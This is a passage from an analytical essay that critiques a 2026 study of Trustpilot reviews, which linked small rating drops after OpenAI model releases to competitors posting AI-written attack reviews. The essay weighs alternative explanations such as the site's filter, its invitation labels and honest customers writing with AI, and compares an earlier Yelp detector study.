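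All these defendants also posted openly or left a link to the product they were selling, so they were almost certain to be identified. If a hidden sponsor has a 1 percent chance of being caught, as in the earlier example, even the 300,000 yuan from the liquor case becomes an expected penalty of only 3,000 yuan, about what the software firm paid. Criminal charges are harder to treat as a business expense because they can send a manager to prison, but they still depend on police finding that manager.

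## The 2026 study of Trustpilot reviews

Police files and court rulings cover only attacks that someone traced. Lerman and colleagues looked for untraced attacks in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews by checking whether reviews became more negative in the days after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. Ratings fell very slightly, and the researchers think the most likely reason is that firms were using AI against their competitors. The study gives fair evidence that ratings shifted but much weaker evidence that competitors were responsible.

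### Ten dates and two kinds of review

The reviews date from 2023 and 2024. Lerman and colleagues listed ten dates in that period when OpenAI, then the leading seller of access to language models, cut prices or released a new model. It only cut prices on four of the dates, only released a new model on four, and did both on two. People who write fake reviews had no control over these dates and little warning of them, so the changes work as a natural experiment.

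For each date, the researchers compared the seven days before with the seven days after and left out the day itself. These windows contain about 2.8 million reviews of 72,298 companies.

A simple before-and-after comparison would also pick up anything else that happened that fortnight, such as a postal strike. The researchers therefore used verified reviews, about 60 percent of the total, as a control group. They assumed that fakers can rarely produce a verified review, so a better model should mainly affect the unverified ones. The hotel study used the same logic when it compared TripAdvisor with Expedia. If U is the average unverified rating and V the average verified rating, the estimate is

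**effect = (U after − U before) − (V after − V before)**

Suppose, using invented figures, that unverified ratings fall from 3.40 to 3.37 stars while verified ratings fall from 4.40 to 4.39. Unverified ratings fell by 0.02 stars more, so the effect is −0.02 stars. The actual calculation compares each company with itself and adjusts for the calendar week. It treats a company's verified reviews on one day as one observation and its unverified reviews that day as another, so a day with one review counts as much as a day with 300.

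### A small fall in ratings

| Dates | Average rating | One-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | −0.017 stars | +0.34 points | −0.46 points |
| Four with new models only | −0.032 stars | +0.70 points | −0.86 points |
| Four with price cuts only | −0.005 stars | −0.02 points | −0.16 points |
| Two with both | −0.011 stars | +0.20 points | −0.34 points |

The results for all ten dates combined and for the new models are statistically significant. The results for price cuts alone, and for the two dates with both a new model and a price cut, are too small to distinguish from chance.

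Unverified reviews were already about one star lower than verified reviews of the same company before any of the releases, so the fall of 0.017 stars widened the gap by less than 2 percent. The windows contain roughly 560,000 unverified reviews written after the ten dates. An extra 0.34 percent of those is about 1,900 one-star reviews over 70 days, or 27 a day across the whole site. This conversion is rough because the study gives quiet days so much weight. Spread evenly, the extra reviews would amount to one for every 38 companies, too few to notice, but the same number could also make up 95 attacks of 20 reviews each.

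The effect was strongest three to five days after a release and then faded. In the week before a release, verified and unverified ratings had moved in parallel, which supports using one as a control for the other. The fading is harder to explain, since a new model is still available after a week. Lerman and colleagues suggest that the reviews came in concentrated waves, or that Trustpilot's filter reacted to them. Their method can't measure longer-lasting effects.

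They also split companies into four equal groups by number of reviews. Ratings fell by 0.035 stars among the companies with the fewest reviews and by 0.022 stars among those with the most, but did not fall measurably in the two middle groups. They argue that a few bad reviews can seriously harm a company that has few reviews, and that a large company has many customers worth taking. But the researchers left out every company with fewer than 50 reviews, so companies in the lowest group had between 50 and 80 each. The comparison therefore covers only 20,224 companies and omits those that a handful of fake reviews could hurt most.

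### The case against competitors

Lerman and colleagues reason that a firm can use AI-written reviews to praise itself or to attack others. Because ratings fell, they infer that attacks increased more than praise did. To explain this, they point to the lower risk of detection and to earlier research suggesting that a negative review has more influence than a positive one. A more capable model can also supply the specific details that a believable complaint needs, whereas almost anyone can write simple praise such as "great service" without help.

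The study describes its estimate as a lower bound on AI activity for two reasons. The estimate captures only the change in the week after a release, so it misses anyone who was already using AI and continued as before. It also misses every review Trustpilot removed. The study puts removals at about 6 percent of submissions, compared with the 11 percent Trustpilot reported for 2025.

The estimate is a lower bound on AI activity only if AI-written fakes caused the fall in ratings.

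The researchers did not identify any review as machine-written or trace any to a competitor. They acknowledge that their data show "changes in review activity but not who generated individual reviews". A competitor's role is therefore an inference from the direction of the ratings.

### No sign of extra one-star reviews

The study found no increase in one-star reviews, as would be expected if attackers were posting more of them. In the main calculation, the number of unverified one-star reviews fell slightly relative to the number of verified ones. This result is unreliable because the two counts were already diverging before the releases, but it doesn't support the theory of an attack.

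The share of one-star reviews can rise without any new one-star reviews if five-star reviews disappear. If a company has 30 one-star and 70 five-star reviews and loses two of the five-star reviews, its one-star share rises from 30 to 30.6 percent. The results by company size fit this possibility. The five-star share fell significantly among the smallest and largest companies, but the rise in the one-star share was not significant in any of the four size groups.

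The total number of reviews, their length and their similarity to one another also showed no reliable change. Lerman and colleagues had expected AI-written reviews to be more alike. To test this, they used software to convert each review into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close it was to the average for its group. After the releases, unverified reviews were if anything slightly less alike. This is only weak evidence against the use of AI, since an attacker can ask a model for variety. The test also left out groups with fewer than ten reviews, where a small attack would often appear.

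The researchers found another possible sign of organised posting. After new models came out, companies were slightly more likely to receive between 20 and 99 unverified reviews in a day. The increase was about 11 such days for every 100,000 days a company was on the site. But these bursts may have been praise, since the researchers counted one-star and five-star reviews together when they looked at extreme ratings.

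### How much depends on a few dates

The study has millions of reviews but only ten dates, and most of the effect comes from four of them. Its margins of error are calculated as if each company were independent evidence. If something unrelated to AI lowered unverified ratings across the whole site during one of those weeks, it would affect thousands of companies at once, and the margins of error would be far too small.

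Ratings fell after eight of the ten dates. If chance alone made ratings equally likely to rise or fall after each date, they would fall after eight or more of them about one time in 18. This crude test ignores the size of the falls, but it suggests that the result is less certain than the published significance levels imply. Running the same analysis on many dates when OpenAI announced nothing would show how often a fall of this size happens by chance.

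The four dates with new models also differ from each other, as the table shows.

| New model | Average rating | One-star share | Days with 20 to 99 reviews, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | −0.039 stars | +0.99 points | +13 |
| GPT-4o mini, 18 July 2024 | −0.012 stars | −0.04 points | −5 |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | −0.036 stars | +1.03 points | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini realtime, 18 December 2024 | −0.036 stars | +1.11 points | +32 |

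GPT-4o mini was by far the cheapest of the four and seems best suited to writing reviews in bulk, but it had the smallest effect. On average, the one-star share didn't rise in the week after its release. Lerman and colleagues tentatively suggest that an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, had no detectable effect because it was expensive. That explanation fits poorly with the result for o1-mini, which cost far more than GPT-4o mini but was followed by a fall in ratings three times as large.

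The December model was designed for live conversation, which makes it an odd choice for writing reviews. The week after its release also ended on Christmas Day, when many honest customers are angry about late presents. Some of them may complain without waiting for an invitation to leave a review, and their complaints would appear among the unverified reviews.

The fall in ratings doesn't depend on Christmas. A simple average of the four falls is 0.031 stars, or 0.029 without December. But excluding December cuts the average increase in bursts from about 10 busy days per 100,000 to 3, so the best evidence of organised posting comes mostly from the week before Christmas.

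### What "unverified" includes

Trustpilot's labels make the bursts look even less suspicious. Trustpilot (2021) said it labelled a review "verified" if its own system had automatically invited the customer after a purchase or other experience. If a company had asked for the review in another way, the label was "invited". The unverified group can therefore include many reviews from genuine customers that a company contacted itself.

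Which?'s *Did travel companies pay their way to better ratings on Trustpilot* describes how Sykes Holiday Cottages gave Trustpilot thousands of email addresses to contact. A mailing like that could easily bring in more than 20 unverified reviews in a day without any AI, a burst that Lerman and colleagues consider unlikely under normal conditions.

Changes in these mailings could also affect ratings, because companies that regularly invite reviews have higher averages. Suppose invited reviews in the unverified group average 4.4 stars and unprompted ones 3.0. If the invited share fell by only 1.2 percentage points, the group's average would fall by 0.017 stars, the entire reported effect. Companies have no obvious reason to send fewer invitations after an OpenAI release, but with so few release dates, a drop could have coincided with them by chance.

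### Honest customers with the same tools

Some of the complaints may have come from real customers who used AI to write them. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026), a study of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cites evidence from Sang and Bae that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaints to the same agency. By August 2024, AI had written or substantially changed an estimated 17.7 percent of the text, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

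Similarly, in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) detected AI use in Yelp and Amazon reviews and, for part of their analysis, followed the same reviewers as their use of AI changed. Reviewers with a history on a site may well be ordinary customers who have started writing with AI.

This explanation has weaknesses too. AI help with wording lowers a company's rating only if it leads people to post complaints they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Those extra complaints should have increased the number of one-star reviews, just as an attack should. The estimated AI share of the financial complaints had also reached 15.3 percent by August 2023 and rose only slightly over the next year, despite the release of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Honest use of AI was common enough to make machine-written text poor evidence of fraud, but it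 doesn't easily explain a sudden fall in ratings that fades within a week.

### What the filter leaves behind

Lerman and colleagues could study only the reviews that Trustpilot had left up. If its filter always removes more praise than attacks, that bias cancels out in a comparison of the weeks before and after a new model's release, unless the model leads to more fake praise and more fake attacks.

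In the earlier example of a filter that misses most attacks, 90 fake five-star reviews and 80 fake one-star reviews got through. If a model release prompted a wave like that, ratings would fall as though firms had mainly used the model to attack competitors, even though only a tenth of the fakes submitted were attacks. Lerman and colleagues accept that this could have happened.

The filter might have lowered ratings without any attacks. Trustpilot's software looks for suspicious patterns in devices, locations and timing, and the company said in its 2021 report that 14.7 percent of the reviews taken offline were false alarms. A wave of fake praise could therefore lead the software to remove some honest five-star reviews too. The five-star share would then fall and the one-star share would rise, even if the number of one-star reviews stayed the same.

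The researchers reply that a general change in filtering would not mainly affect the companies with the fewest and the most reviews. This is reasonable, but the evidence for that pattern is weak, because the fall in ratings among the smallest companies is significant only at the 10 percent level. Also, a filter that flags unusual activity may well affect large and small companies differently.

There is little public evidence of how the filter treats praise and attacks. MediaCat's *Trustpilot lifts a lid on fake reviews* reports that half of the reviews flagged by consumers gave five stars and a quarter gave one star. In the later Trustpilot data, 72 percent of published reviews gave five stars and 15 percent gave one, so consumers may flag one-star reviews at a higher rate than five-star ones. But the flagging figures are old, and the software may behave differently from consumers.

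### An earlier study that found praise

Gambetti and Han (2023), in *Combat AI With AI*, had reached what looks like the opposite result. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 models write a fake version of each of 12,000 reviews by trusted Yelp users. They then trained a detector, which told the real reviews from the fakes with 95.5 percent accuracy. People scored 57 percent on a similar test.

Gambetti and Han then ran the detector on 131,266 other reviews of New York restaurants, which were written from 2021 to mid-2022 and had passed Yelp's filter. It flagged 8.48 percent as AI-written. The flagged reviews averaged 4.37 stars, against 3.94 for the rest, and came from people who had posted fewer reviews. They were also more common at restaurants with slightly fewer visitors. This pattern looks much more like firms praising themselves than attacking others.

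But people probably wrote many of the flagged reviews. Judging by its test scores, the detector wrongly flags about 4.2 percent of human reviews. At that rate, it would have flagged about 5,500 of the New York reviews even if people had written all of them, half the number it did flag. The true error rate may have been higher, because the detector's training examples of human writing came from Yelp's most experienced reviewers. The flagged reviews were much shorter than the rest and used simpler words, but many ordinary diners also write that way when they have enjoyed a meal. When Gambetti and Han counted only the cases where the detector was at least 99 percent confident, just 0.10 percent of the New York reviews remained, or about 130, and these were even more positive.

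The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Gambetti and Han asked which reviews looked machine-written before ChatGPT existed, while Lerman and colleagues measured how ratings changed after later models came out. Most AI-written reviews could be praise even if each new model brought a few more attacks. Neither study establishes who wrote the reviews or whether they were fake. Yelp tells reviewers to write their own text, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, so a diner who uses ChatGPT to review a real meal still breaks its rules.

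### Records that could settle it

Each explanation predicts something that the public reviews don't show.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Competitors ordered attacks | Reviewers with no matching orders, shared devices, and payments or messages from a competitor |
| Real customers used AI to complain | Reviewers who match orders and use their own devices |
| The filter removed more praise | A jump in removed five-star reviews after each release |
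| Companies sent fewer invitations | Fewer unverified reviews labelled "invited" |

Trustpilot could check much of this itself. It holds the removed reviews and the device and location data behind each account, and it records whether a reviewer was invited. It could give researchers the removed reviews by date and star rating without naming anyone. Only the reviewed companies can match reviewers to orders. They have an interest in saying a critic was never a customer, so someone independent would need to check a sample.

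Account records might identify only a review broker. But a pattern across many attacks could point to a competitor, for example if the same accounts repeatedly gave one star to a company and five stars to one of its rivals.

Lerman and colleagues could also run an easier test with the reviews they already have. If competitors were behind the fall in ratings, it should be largest where a victim's lost customers have few other companies to choose from, as it was for hotels with a competitor next door. The researchers could sort companies by trade and location, then compare markets with two or three close competitors to those with dozens. They could also check whether a company's nearest competitor gained five-star reviews in the same week. A clear difference would still not identify who paid for any review, but late Christmas parcels and customers using ChatGPT would be much less likely to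 cause it.
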